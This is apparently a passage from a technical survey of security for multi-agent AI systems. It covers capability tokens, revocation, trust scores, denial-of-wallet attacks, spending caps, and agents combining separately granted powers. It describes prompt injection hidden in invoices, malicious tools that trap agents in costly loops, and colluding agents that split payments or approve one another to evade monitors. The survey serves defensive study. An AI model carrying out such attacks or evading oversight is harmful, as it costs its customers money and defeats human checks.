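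Niyikiza's March version has similar risks. It allows regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and some take an enormous time to reject certain inputs. Niyikiza recommends limiting the time for such checks, the size of tokens and the nesting of rules. Verifiers must also check a token's signature before reading most of its contents. This keeps strangers from making them process elaborate malformed data, but a compromised agent with a valid token can still reach the later checks.

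One of those later checks matches the conditions in a child token to the conditions in its parent. The basic procedure tries one assignment after another, backtracking when one fails. Suppose both tokens have twelve numerical limits on the same argument, and every child limit satisfies each of the parent's first eleven limits but not the last. The procedure would try 12!, or about 479 million, assignments before rejecting the token. This figure is calculated from the published procedure; Niyikiza does not report such an attack. A standard matching algorithm avoids the problem, but the March version allows implementers to use one without requiring it.

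Verifiers can reduce these risks by accepting only simple rules and setting a strict time limit. This makes delegation less flexible, since an honest agent with an unusual but legitimate rule must ask the issuer for a new token. A verifier should also count failed checks against the customer's rate limit. Otherwise an agent could keep its allowance while sending invalid tokens that take a lot of computation to check.

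### When revocation fails

In AgentCap, a company can stop an entire runaway delegation tree by revoking the orchestrator's token, but only while the revocation record is available. If the gateway could not reach the record, it would have to refuse every call or risk accepting revoked tokens. Refusing calls is safer for confidential data, but it would let an attacker who overloads the revocation service stop every agent that relies on it.

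Short-lived tokens reduce the need for revocation. The first version of AIP uses tokens that last less than an hour, and Niyikiza deliberately leaves revoking individual tokens out of scope to allow offline verification. But short lifetimes move some of the load to the issuer. If all 156 agents in the earlier tree got their tokens directly from the issuer, hour-long tokens would require 156 requests an hour and five-minute tokens would require 1,872. With offline delegation, only the first agent has to contact the issuer, which takes 12 requests an hour with five-minute tokens. An issuer outage would still stop the whole tree within five minutes, because no child token can outlive its parent.

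Revocation may also come too late to stop work that is already in a queue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which a controller cancels a task and revokes its token, and the local process exits, but a remote worker can still carry out a message that a queue accepted earlier. They propose that each provider install a fence, a rule that rejects further actions under the old authority at the point where those actions would take effect.

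In Zhu and Wang's tests, two runs that only cancelled the task still accepted a scheduled action, as did one that retired the authority centrally but installed no fence. Runs that retired the authority and installed a fence rejected the action, including one after a restart. The tests did not involve real providers, so they support the design's logic more than its reliability in practice.

An unreachable provider cannot confirm that its fence is in place, so Zhu and Wang's protocol reports "indeterminate" rather than treating the timeout as success. This is sensible, but a single unresponsive provider could keep a company's agents stopped if the company waits for confirmation before restarting them. The company could instead start new work under fresh authority with a separate budget, leaving enough capacity for any old calls that still arrive.

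### Trust scores that an attacker might lower

AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default. Each anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second anomaly. After the third, AgentCap revokes all its capabilities and isolates it. Refused requests count as anomalies because they may show that an agent is probing for gaps in the policy.

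AgentCap isolates an agent after three refused requests, and an attacker could probably use this protection to disable an honest agent. This is an inference from AgentCap's rules, since Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not discuss such an attack. A supplier could hide text in several invoices that tells the reader agent to make forbidden requests. AgentCap would refuse each request, so no forbidden action would take place, but after the third refusal it would isolate the agent and stop the reconciliation.

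The supplier would need roughly nine invoices on average. This estimate assumes that each invoice has the same chance of provoking one refused request as attacks on GPT-5.4 had of succeeding on AgentDojo without AgentCap, which was about a third.

An agent's score recovers much more slowly than it falls. After each normal outcome, AgentCap closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so an agent that falls from 0.8 to 0.56 needs 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8. The printed banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. Even a perfect score falls to 0.7 after one anomaly, so a single refused request would suspend an agent's new payments.

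In the tree of 156 agents, three refused requests from the first agent could also stop the 155 agents below it, because their tokens all derive from its token.

The available evidence does not show how serious this problem is. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 completed 75.04% of users' tasks under attack with AgentCap and 75.68% without it, so AgentCap's refusals caused little disruption. But these tasks were short and separate, and an agent that carries one score through hundreds of invoices would be more exposed to disruption.

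Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 configurations that isolated an agent after one to ten anomalies. Requiring ten would make it harder for a supplier to disable the reader agent, but would also give a compromised agent more attempts to find a gap. When the provenance check shows that a refused argument came only from one invoice, the system could quarantine that invoice instead of isolating the agent. The agent could then keep its score and continue with the other suppliers.

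## How one permitted request can be made very expensive

Call budgets and rate limits count requests, but one request to a language model may cost a fraction of a cent and another several dollars. An attacker who cannot add requests can make each one cost more, or keep an agent busy until it has used all its permitted requests. This is called denial of wallet, a term from serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs customers' code on demand and charges for each run. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) credit Kelly, Glavin and Barrett with formalising the idea for serverless computing in 2021.

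### Why the price comes after the work

A language model processes the prompt and then needs another pass for every token it generates, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ThinkTrap*. The computation a response requires therefore grows roughly in proportion to its length, which nobody knows until the model stops. Many models also generate a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and the provider charges for it even if the customer never sees it.

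In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) contrasts model providers' charges with those on blockchains such as Ethereum, where the system sets the cost of each operation and software can calculate it in advance. A model provider counts the tokens afterwards, using its own method of dividing text into tokens and its own price list.

For a session of several model calls, the listed cost is

*C* = Σ (*a* *pₖ* + *b* *oₖ*),

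where *pₖ* and *oₖ* are the numbers of input and output tokens in call *k*, and *a* and *b* are the prices per token. Long reasoning raises *o*, repeated tool calls add terms to the sum, and a growing context raises *p*. Output usually costs more than input. At the prices Zhang and colleagues used for two of their models, an output token cost four times as much as an input token.

### Paying for the same context again

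A model needs the earlier part of a conversation to continue it, so each new call usually includes all the previous tool results. The customer therefore pays for a result again on every later turn. Zhang and colleagues call such content "persistent billable state".

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of *P* tokens, and each tool result adds *T* tokens. If nothing else grows, the input to call *n* is *P* + (*n* − 1)*T*, and the total input over *N* calls is

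*NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)*T* / 2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. In the following example, the reader agent starts with 2,000 tokens and opens one invoice between consecutive model calls.

| Model calls | Total input, 1,000-token invoices | Total input, 10,000-token invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 tokens | 110,000 tokens |
| 10 | 65,000 tokens | 470,000 tokens |
| 20 | 230,000 tokens | 1,940,000 tokens |

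At $2 per million input tokens, 20 calls cost $0.46 with the shorter invoices and $3.88 with the longer ones. A supplier that controls only its own invoice can still add to the bill. If the first invoice has 9,000 tokens of padding, the company pays for that padding in all 19 later calls, which adds about $0.34.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on six model families, using a malicious tool with an ordinary interface. The basic version returned plausible partial results with useless padding and suggested another call. Other versions changed the format of the padding, spread the loop across several tools, began with small results, provoked long responses from the model, or adjusted the size of their output to stay below any limit they detected. The tool needed no access to the victim's passwords or files.

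In the most extreme of 243 runs, the total input was 14,293 times the input to the first call. This ratio exaggerates the danger, because the sessions began with a request of only two to ten tokens and one harmless session reached a ratio of 209. Prices are more informative. The 69 attacked sessions with a listed price cost a median of $0.72 and at most $3.40, while the nine harmless ones cost a median of $0.014 and at most $0.025.

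Most of this difference seems to come from how long the attack keeps the agent working. When Zhang and colleagues compared sessions with four turns and four tool calls, the basic attack cost only 25% more than harmless work on one provider and 31% more on another. On Llama-3.3-70B, the basic attack always ended within two turns, while the version that began with small results used far more input.

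Many providers charge less for repeated input that they have cached, but the savings vary. In one set of tests, caching reduced the total cost by 50.2% at Mistral and by 0.9% at Groq, where only 2% of the input came from the cache.

The victim is the customer, who pays for worthless processing. If the customer has set a spending limit, the agent may also stop before finishing its task. The provider receives payment for the extra work, although that work may take capacity from other users.

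### Loops through tools

A malicious tool that returns little text can still make a request use a lot of resources by getting the agent to call tools repeatedly. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built 14 such tools in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*. Some prompted the agent to repeat a call with a higher count, some sent it back through a series of checks, and some added unrelated subtasks. The steps formed a loop even though each one looked reasonable.

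The team added these tools to 44 ordinary ones available to Qwen-Code, a coding agent, and gave the agent seven programming problems that every model could solve without them. The averages were:

| Model | Tokens without malicious tools | Tokens with malicious tools | Increase in tokens | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 times | 2.6 times |
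| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 times | 27.5 times |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 times | 9.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 times | 7.1 times |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 times | 10.4 times |

These conditions favoured the attacker. Almost a quarter of the available tools were malicious, and a session could last 1,000 turns. A company that vetted its tools and allowed fewer turns would probably lose much less. With a more general agent, which had 14 malicious tools among 114, the largest increase was 14.59 times.

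The extra cost can be hard to notice because the answers may still be right. On a set of difficult science questions, most models were about as accurate as usual but used 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. A company that monitored only the quality of its agent's answers would miss the attack. On a set of coding problems, however, the accuracy of three models fell below 10%, which would be hard to overlook.

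*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack designed to stay hidden, in which a malicious tool server lengthens the exchange and makes each turn wordier but still lets the agent complete its task. Zhang and colleagues report that this attack increased output by up to 658 times. The company pays for the extra tokens but has little reason to investigate, because the answer is correct.

Loops can also prevent the task from succeeding. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack in which a tool's description requires a follow-up step that breaks the database connection the agent has just opened. The agent's code fails, so the agent writes new code, follows the same instruction and fails again. Automatic retries make this worse. An agent that works one step at a time gives a person a chance to intervene between failures.

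### Long responses on shared hardware

An attacker can also cause harm as an ordinary customer, without a malicious tool. Li and colleagues searched for short prompts that make a model write for as long as possible. Without access to the model's internal workings, their program generated a candidate prompt, measured the length of the response, and used that to choose the next candidates. The prompts were only 20 tokens long, so a limit on input length would not have stopped them.

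The team tested eight models and limited each response to 4,096 tokens. On nearly all of them, the search produced longer responses than four earlier methods, which included asking hard questions and requesting more detail. At the listed price of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most expensive of the eight, a maximum-length response cost about four cents.

Here the attacker pays for the requests, or uses a free service, and the main victims are the provider and its other customers. On a private server with 16 processors, five such requests a minute reduced throughput to as little as 1% of normal and increased response times up to 100-fold. In extreme cases the service failed completely. A commercial provider would usually allow a customer to send requests at that rate.

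The server test shows that a low rate of requests can overload a small installation, but it is weak evidence about how a large provider with thousands of processors would fare. On the commercial services, Li and colleagues measured the length of the responses, not the effect on other users. An attacker would probably need many accounts to cause a comparable slowdown on those services.

If an agent passed such a prompt to its model, the agent's owner would pay for the response as well. Li and colleagues did not test this, but a supplier could try to put such a prompt in an invoice.

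### Accidents without an attacker

Agents also run up large bills when nobody is attacking them. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent software projects and found 63 confirmed cases of overspending between 2023 and 2026. Another 47 entries recorded related issues, such as requests to add a spending limit.

In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of a fault in how it shortened its context. Elsewhere, a component meant to observe an agent's work sent up to two million tokens in a single model call. Of all 110 entries, 27 were caused by an agent that kept retrying a failed step, the most common cause, and 11 by agents that delegated work to other agents.

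The catalogue shows that this problem recurs in independently developed software, but not how common it is. Khan selected the projects partly because they had reported such problems, and included no closed products. Two people largely agreed on which entries were confirmed incidents but only moderately on the causes, so the counts by cause are less reliable. In a second sample of 20 projects that Khan chose by popularity, 12 had similar reports, although only one person classified them.

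*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports accidents involving agents with access to email, a chat service and files. The agents fell into long conversations that used up resources. After harmless requests, they also started background processes with no stopping condition. Lee and colleagues saw models enter long loops on hard programming problems even without malicious tools.

The customer pays for all these accidents, as in an attack through a tool. Detecting malicious text would not have prevented the accidents, because they involved none. A spending limit works against both accidents and attacks.

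### Reserving the worst case

Checking the total after each call and stopping at the limit doesn't prevent overspending, because the last call may already have gone over. Khan compared five similar controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a limit of two cents. Some counted steps or turns, and others added up the cost after each call. All five let the agent exceed the limit in all 30 runs. In a related test, step limits allowed spending of nearly 14 times the budget.

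The alternative is Agent libOS's method of reserving the most a call could cost and later charging the measured amount. With the prices *a* and *b* from before, the reservation is

*R* = *aE* + *bM*,

where *E* is a high estimate of the number of input tokens and *M* is the maximum number of output tokens. The software refuses the call if *R* is more than the remaining budget. Spending cannot exceed the budget as long as *E* and *M* are true upper limits, the prices stay the same and the provider reports usage correctly. Khan's version stayed within the limit in all 30 runs, and in 160 more varied ones.

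Reservations can block work the budget could have covered. Suppose input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10. A call with 10,000 input tokens and at most 4,000 output tokens reserves $0.06, but costs only $0.025 if the response has 500 tokens. After two such calls, an agent that started with $0.10 has $0.05 left. The software refuses a third call because it would need to reserve $0.06, although the remaining money would probably cover two more.

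Khan's standard estimate typically reserved four to six times the actual cost. In a trial with a five-cent limit, the software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 after spending about four cents. Having the provider count the input tokens first allows a more accurate estimate, but this added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Khan also used the programming language Rust to prevent mistakes when several agents share a budget. Rust's compiler can enforce that a value has only one owner. In Khan's design, spending or splitting a budget uses up the old value and returns a new one. Code that copies a budget, or uses it after giving it to another agent, does not compile.

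In a test of this design, three agents each made a call at the same time. Each call cost 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Every control estimated the cost at 31 units before allowing a call.

| Control | Budget | Calls allowed | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Typed budget, split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 |
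| Typed budget, split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, checking and deducting were separate steps, so the three agents together overspent. The typed budget prevented this, but it split the 60 units into 20 per agent, which was too little for any of them to start. Two calls would have fitted within the budget, but the locked counter refused the second because two reservations came to 62 units. If it had made the second agent wait for the first call to finish, 37 units would have remained, enough for another reservation.

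The test suggests that typed budgets are useful against programming errors but do not improve the spending limit itself. Khan says this too, and found that a four-line counter worked equally well for a single agent. The design is also of little use to most existing agents, since none of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust.

Worst-case reservation does not cover every cost. Khan warns that a limit on output may not count hidden reasoning, which the provider still charges for. A prompt designed to contain unusually many tokens could also exceed the estimate. If a customer cancels a response partway through, the provider's final usage figure may never arrive.

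### Caps on output and reasoning

A cap on output limits the most expensive part of many calls and sets a definite maximum for a reservation. It also cuts off long but legitimate responses, such as a reconciliation report that covers hundreds of suppliers. The company pays for the incomplete report and may pay again for a second attempt. Similarly, a cap on reasoning may stop the model before it reaches an answer to a difficult problem.

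Neither cap limits the number of calls or the growth of the context. Lee and colleagues tested a related method, NoWait, which suppresses words that a model uses when it starts to reconsider its reasoning. With the malicious tools available, DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15 times as many tokens on mathematics problems. NoWait shortened individual steps but did not stop the attack from adding more of them.

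Shortening the context can reduce a different part of the cost. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping all earlier tool results, dropping them, and replacing them with short factual summaries produced by ordinary software without another model call. On tasks that did not depend on the full earlier results, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the other two methods. On tasks that required earlier results, agents with summaries completed 10 of 12 on one provider and 11 of 12 on the other, but agents completed only 2 of 12 when the software dropped the results.

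Summaries therefore seem much better than deletion, but they work only if the software can identify which facts the agent will need. A summary might omit an unusual clause in an invoice, for example. Summaries also don't help with a loop made of many short results.

### Detecting loops

Developers can look for some loops before an agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that analyses an agent's code for paths that could repeat model calls, tool calls or handoffs without an effective limit. It should help with accidental loops caused by faulty code, but it is less suited to loops that begin with text from a malicious tool, since that text is not in the agent's code.

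A monitor can also watch for repetition while the agent works, but honest agents often repeat themselves. An agent that checks every minute whether a payment has cleared makes the same call each time, and one that reads a long list may request page after page. When Zhang and colleagues stopped agents after five consecutive turns with tool calls, they interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows in one test, which needed eight to twelve steps each.

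They then applied the turn limit only when the context was also growing suspiciously. This removed all 60 interruptions, and their full set of controls still stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay, although recorded attacks cannot adapt to a defence.

An attacker can avoid a search for repeated text by changing the wording or using several tools in turn. Some reasoning also uses many tokens without repeating itself. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) distinguishes models that cycle through the same phrases until they reach the output cap from models that keep reconsidering a problem in new words. A repetition detector would catch only the first kind. The second kind may also be doing useful work, and it is hard to detect when such a model has stopped making progress.

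### Spending caps

A cap on total spending limits the cost of long responses, repeated calls and growing context. But an honest task may cost as much as an attack. Zhang and colleagues gave agents 24 long tasks with a fixed cap of $0.10, and the agents completed 13. A second policy raised the cap to $0.13 and then $0.16 when software outside the model verified that the agent had reached set milestones. Under this policy the agents completed 22 tasks, at an average cost of $0.113 instead of $0.099.

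The second policy also allowed more spending, so the comparison does not show that checking progress works better than a fixed cap of $0.16. The advantage of checking progress is that an agent stuck in a loop never gets the higher cap. The check requires milestones that software can verify, such as the number of invoices that match a ledger entry. The agent's own progress report would not be enough, because a malicious tool could influence it.

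The agent's owner can enforce such a cap, but faulty or compromised software might bypass it, so Khan considers a cap enforced by the provider stronger. The main weakness of a provider's cap is that it usually applies to a whole account or organisation, so it cannot distinguish one agent's runaway spending from another's useful work. It also leaves out spending with other providers, and it does not protect other customers from an attacker who floods the service with expensive requests while staying within their own cap.

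Once an account reaches its cap, every agent that depends on it stops. With a monthly cap of $500, about 147 sessions at $3.40 each would exhaust an account that could have paid for 20,000 sessions at $0.025 each. The cap limits the company's loss, but it also lets an attacker turn denial of wallet into denial of service. The invoice company could reduce this risk by giving urgent payments a separate account that the reader agent could not use.

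## How agents combine powers that were granted separately

Keeping urgent payments in a separate account prevents the reader agent from spending that money itself, but it could still get another agent to spend it. Similarly, a group of agents with narrow grants can together do something that the company would never have allowed any one of them to do.

### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permission is what it may do directly to the objects it can access. Its authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice can send Bob messages and is willing to copy the text to him, Bob has authority to read the file, even though he lacks permission.

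The proxy argument applies to actions as well as data. Suppose agent B holds a capability to pay suppliers and agent A does not. If A can send B a message and B acts on it, A can cause a payment. B does not pass its token to A, so there is no delegation for the attenuation rule to check. The gateway finds only that B is making a payment with its own valid token.

The argument depends on B being willing, and a table of permissions does not record whether it is. If B is a language model, a plausible request may be enough to make it willing.

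Papers use the word "authority" in different senses, which can cause confusion. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, also from 2003, Miller and colleagues use it for a program's ability to access a resource, which is closer to what *Paradigm Regained* calls permission. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use it in a similarly narrow way when they write that in AgentCap "communication therefore does not imply authority". They are right that a message gives its recipient no new access to tools, but in Miller and Shapiro's sense, authority spreads through communication with a willing agent.

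Miller and Shapiro observe that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. The reader agent is permitted only to read the ledger and compare invoices. But if the poster agent publishes whatever the reader agent sends it, the reader agent's authority includes publishing to the supplier page.

Phone apps combined separately granted permissions before AI agents did. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes two Android apps, one with access to Gmail credentials and the other with access to the internet, that could steal the credentials only by working together. For agents, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a sequence of individually authorised calls whose combined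 effect exceeds the intended scope.

### Passing ledger data to the poster

The invoice agents fit this pattern when the poster agent publishes a balance that the reader agent has sent it. Published notes can also reveal a balance without stating it. Suppose one agent is allowed to publish the total owed to all 20 suppliers, and another is allowed to publish the total for the 19 suppliers without disputes. If the totals are $500,000 and $463,000, anyone who knows which supplier is in dispute can work out that the company owes that supplier $37,000. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls this kind of disclosure composition, and says controls on individual steps address it less than any other privacy harm.

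One remedy is to forbid certain combinations of powers. In AgentCap, the policy's author sorts capabilities into groups and states which groups no one may combine. Before issuing a token, the policy engine compares it with the capabilities already held in the same session. If the company forbade combining ledger access with posting to suppliers, the engine would refuse whichever token was requested second.

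AgentCap can also analyse a policy before anyone uses it. The analysis classifies every pair of capabilities as permitted or prohibited, finds the largest set of capabilities that agents could hold at once, and checks whether agents could have access to sensitive data and an outside channel at the same time. Six of the 28 pairs were prohibited in a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, as were nine of the 55 pairs in a banking policy with 11. The analysis found no dangerous combination of data access and an outside channel in either policy. It also found that conflicting rules in the customer-service policy prevented any agent from deleting a customer record, even legitimately.

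These rules have gaps. AgentCap turns a ban on three groups into bans on each pair, so it cannot permit every pair while forbidding all three together. It is also unclear whether an expired token still counts as held. If it doesn't, the reader agent could read the ledger at 10:00 and the poster agent could obtain its token at 10:06, after the ledger token had expired.

Muruaga's monitor avoids the problem of expired tokens because it keeps a history of actions. It can also forbid sequences of more than two actions. In one test, an agent read data, wrote it to an intermediate location and then sent it to an internal recipient. No rule forbade any pair of these actions, but a rule against the whole sequence stopped the attack.

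Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome, under three main assumptions. For each forbidden outcome, the list of forbidden pairs must include at least one pair that the outcome requires. The list must not change during the session, and the monitor must decide requests one at a time. If it decided them in parallel, simultaneous requests from the reader agent and the poster agent might both pass before the monitor had recorded either.

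The most demanding of these assumptions is that the list is complete. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, Muruaga's monitor blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. A company can check its list only against the bad outcomes it has thought of.

A bigger problem is that the invoice company's task requires the forbidden pair. Schneider's rule against sending after reading has the same problem. Muruaga lets a task's declared purpose override a forbidden pair, but the proof no longer covers that pair. Forbidding combinations therefore works best for powers that no legitimate task needs together, such as reading payroll records and posting to suppliers.

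Forbidding certain combinations of powers prevents agents from completing some tasks. Muruaga's full monitor lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points when the experimenters simulated a person granting approvals, and by 13.9 points when nobody granted them. These figures cover all the monitor's checks, so the forbidden combinations account for only part of the loss.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

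A more flexible rule makes an agent's later access depend on what it has already read. Brewer and Nash published the best-known version, often called the Chinese Wall, in 1989. It groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A consultant may start with any company in a class, but after opening its files may not open a competitor's.

The invoice company could treat competing suppliers as one class. An agent that had opened one supplier's ledger entries could not open a competitor's, even if the invoice contained hidden instructions to do so. This would protect competitors' balances while still letting the agent report on the supplier whose invoice it was processing.

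If the monitor restricted each agent's access separately, two agents could each open one supplier's entries and then exchange what they had read. The monitor would therefore have to keep one history for all the agents that can communicate with each other. With 20 competing suppliers, the company would need 20 separate groups of agents, and no group could compare one supplier's prices with another's. That is probably acceptable for reconciling invoices, but it would prevent an agent from choosing the cheapest supplier.

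### Splitting a payment

Agents can also combine powers of the same kind. Suppose the invoice company requires a manager to approve any payment above 5,000, but has ten payment agents that may each pay up to 1,000 a day without approval. If all ten pay the same supplier 1,000 on the same day, the supplier receives 10,000 and no manager sees a request.

The problem here is that the approval rule applies to each payment separately. It was not caused by copied budgets, since the company deliberately gave each agent its own allowance. Muruaga's monitor also scores each action separately, based on how irreversible it is, how much damage it could do and how sensitive its data is, and requires approval when the score exceeds a threshold. Ten small payments might all score below that threshold. Muruaga adds cumulative budgets for this reason, but they help only if all ten agents share the same record.

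The company could instead count payments by recipient or by task. The following calculation assumes each agent tries to pay 1,000 and the company adds a limit of 5,000 per recipient or per task.

| How the ten agents pay | Only the agents' own limits | With a limit per recipient | With a limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one recipient | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Ten tasks, one recipient | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
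| One task, ten recipients | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Ten tasks, ten recipients | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last row is a serious weakness if one person controls all ten recipients. The monitor would have to know who owns each account, which a token does not show. An attacker could also wait for the limit to reset, since a daily limit of 5,000 per recipient allows 10,000 over two days.

Limits per recipient also delay legitimate payments. A supplier with a genuine invoice for 8,000 would have to wait for approval. And because the agents share the count, an agent whose payment is refused learns something about what the others have paid, as with the shared balances discussed earlier.

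AgentCap's provenance check would stop all ten payments if the recipient came only from an outside document, but it does not help when the recipient is a real supplier named in the user's task.

### Mutual approval

Companies often require a second party to approve sensitive actions. This two-key principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, assumes that the keyholders judge independently. If the keyholders are agents, agent A could approve agent B's payment and B could later approve A's. A rule against self-approval would not stop them, because neither agent would be approving its own request.

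*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures how many participants an action really requires. For each outcome, such as deleting a file outside a project, it finds the smallest groups of people and agents that can cause it. The paper applies this method to 599 outcomes in three coding agents.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the main assistant can request approval from the user or, in another mode, from a reviewing model. In both modes, 597 of the 599 outcomes were possible, and 279 of them required a second participant. Full access made only two more outcomes possible, but it let the assistant bring about all 599 alone.

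Adding agents does not necessarily add checks. Helpers created by the Codex assistant inherited its permissions and could bring about the same outcomes on their own. Chen and colleagues call this replication and contrast it with separation, in which a new participant becomes necessary. Codex's reviewing model could also bring about 134 of the outcomes without the assistant.

Counting participants also overstates safety, because Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate participant, even one that is careless or depends on the others. They note that human approvers accept most permission prompts.

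Two agents running on the same model are especially likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a poisoned invoice misleads each agent 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, it would mislead both only 1% of the time. If both read the same text and reacted to it in the same way, it would mislead both 10% of the time, and the second agent would add no protection. The second agent would be more useful as a reviewer if it saw only the recipient, the amount and the matching ledger entry, not the invoice's free text.

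Muruaga ties each approval to one exact action, its parameters and the session, and allows it to be used only once. This prevents an agent from getting approval for one payment and using it for another. However, the design assumes that an attacker cannot compromise the approval service, which is much harder to defend if another agent supplies the approvals.

Forbidding reciprocal approvals does not stop three agents from approving one another in a circle. Choosing reviewers at random works better. If three of ten agents are compromised, a compromised agent has a 22% chance of drawing a compromised reviewer from the other nine. If two reviewers must approve, the chance that both are compromised is about 3%. These figures apply if honest reviewers always refuse and the agent gets only one attempt. With five attempts, the chances rise to 72% and 13%, so the monitor should also limit how often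 an agent can resubmit a request.

### Cutting communication

The proxy argument fails if the agents cannot communicate. Miller and colleagues point out that in most capability systems, Alice can give Bob a capability only if she already has access to Bob. A designer who distrusts Bob can therefore deny Alice that access. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro apply the same reasoning to authority. Programs can affect each other only along permitted paths, and no new path can appear between two groups that start out disconnected.

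This lets an analyst assess authority from a diagram of who can send messages to whom. If there is no path between two agents, neither can act as the other's proxy, but if there is one, they might be able to, depending on what the programs along it do.

A system can control transfers of data and capabilities separately. Boebert argued in 1984 that capability systems cannot keep secrets from flowing to a less trusted level. In his example, a program at the lower level stores a capability to write to that level. A program at the higher level reads this capability and uses it to send secrets down. Miller and colleagues reply that most capability systems control the two kinds of transfer separately, so the higher program can read data from below without obtaining a capability to write there.

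The invoice company could use such a one-way arrangement to let public invoices reach the reader agent and let nothing back out. But the poster agent would then have nothing to report. Removing only the direct link between the two agents would accomplish little, because the orchestrator could still pass the balance along.

Miller and Shapiro's analysis suggests a compromise, because knowing how a program on the path behaves gives a tighter bound on authority. The company could put a fixed program between the agents and have it pass on only the four permitted status words. The poster agent would then never receive a balance in plain text, although the reader agent could still encode one over many messages. The analysis also excludes covert and side channels, so a diagram of permitted messages would not show signals through the shared provider.

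A large system may have too many paths to examine by hand. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a formal test for possible collusion. The test flags different agents that influence one another and hold powers that are dangerous together, even if the agents belong to separate workflows. A large group of connected agents does not trigger the test by itself. If one agent holds both powers, the test reports a separation-of-duty problem instead, because that agent can combine them alone. These reports would help a company decide which links to remove first.

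### When several agents are compromised

Many security tests assume that an attacker controls only one agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) measured how much a compromised sub-agent could reach in 2,000 simulated scenarios. It could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment with a broad credential, but an average of only 1.5 with an attenuated token. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, but attenuation should produce a reduction of this kind.

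They did not test several sub-agents working together. By simple addition, ten compromised sub-agents could perform at most about 15 actions on average, a tiny fraction of 8,100. But 15 actions form 105 pairs, and the average does not show whether one of those pairs would let the sub-agents read a secret and send it out.

Muruaga also assumes a single compromised participant, but discusses the case of several. The proof that an agent can reach no more than its parent still holds, because it does not depend on who is honest. The guarantee against forbidden combinations also holds within each session. Muruaga concludes that the remaining risk comes from coordination across sessions.

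That conclusion is correct about the proofs but somewhat understates the damage. The proof about reach limits which resources each agent can affect, but not what two compromised agents can do in total if each has its own copy of a budget. The guarantee about combinations still depends on a complete list, which must cover more combinations for a group of agents. A reviewer may also be among the compromised agents.

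*GUARDTs* (2026) proves a bound on such groups' access to data that several computers copy and update independently. Any of the computers may be malicious. The proof traces a chain of delegations back from a malicious computer to the last honest one that granted access. Later delegations can only narrow that grant, so the malicious computers cannot expand it by passing it among themselves. The bound applies to the group as a whole, so one member can still benefit from a permission that an honest computer gave only to another.

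In DelegateGuard, Tran-Truong and colleagues tested a setup where one worker wrote to a shared memory and another read from it. They found that collusion between these siblings opened no new path, because the monitor never gives a worker a sink that its parent lacked.

This result is weaker than it may appear, because the sibling can have a sink that the first worker lacked, provided their parent had it. The invoice orchestrator can reach the supplier page, so it can legitimately give the poster agent access to that page. The reader agent may then reach suppliers through the poster agent, although its own grant doesn't include that sink. Accurate data labels would prevent this if they stayed attached to the data through every message in between.

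The result also requires a correct grant at the top of the chain. If the orchestrator has an unnecessary outside address, it can pass that address to a worker without breaking any rule. A legitimate sink that outsiders can read also defeats the protection, as DelegateGuard's proposition about permitted sinks predicts. Finally, every action must go through the monitor, because a worker that can open its own network connection does not need its sibling's help.

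In practice, the grant at the top is often too broad. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) observes that companies usually grant permissions by role but assign work by task, so agents can do much more than their current task requires. Its claim that real systems cannot limit permissions to single tasks seems too strong as a general claim, because AgentCap issues tokens for individual requests in its benchmark tests. But those tests used policies written in advance for a small set of tools, and keeping such policies accurate would be much harder for a company whose assignments change every hour.

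### Different sessions and organisations

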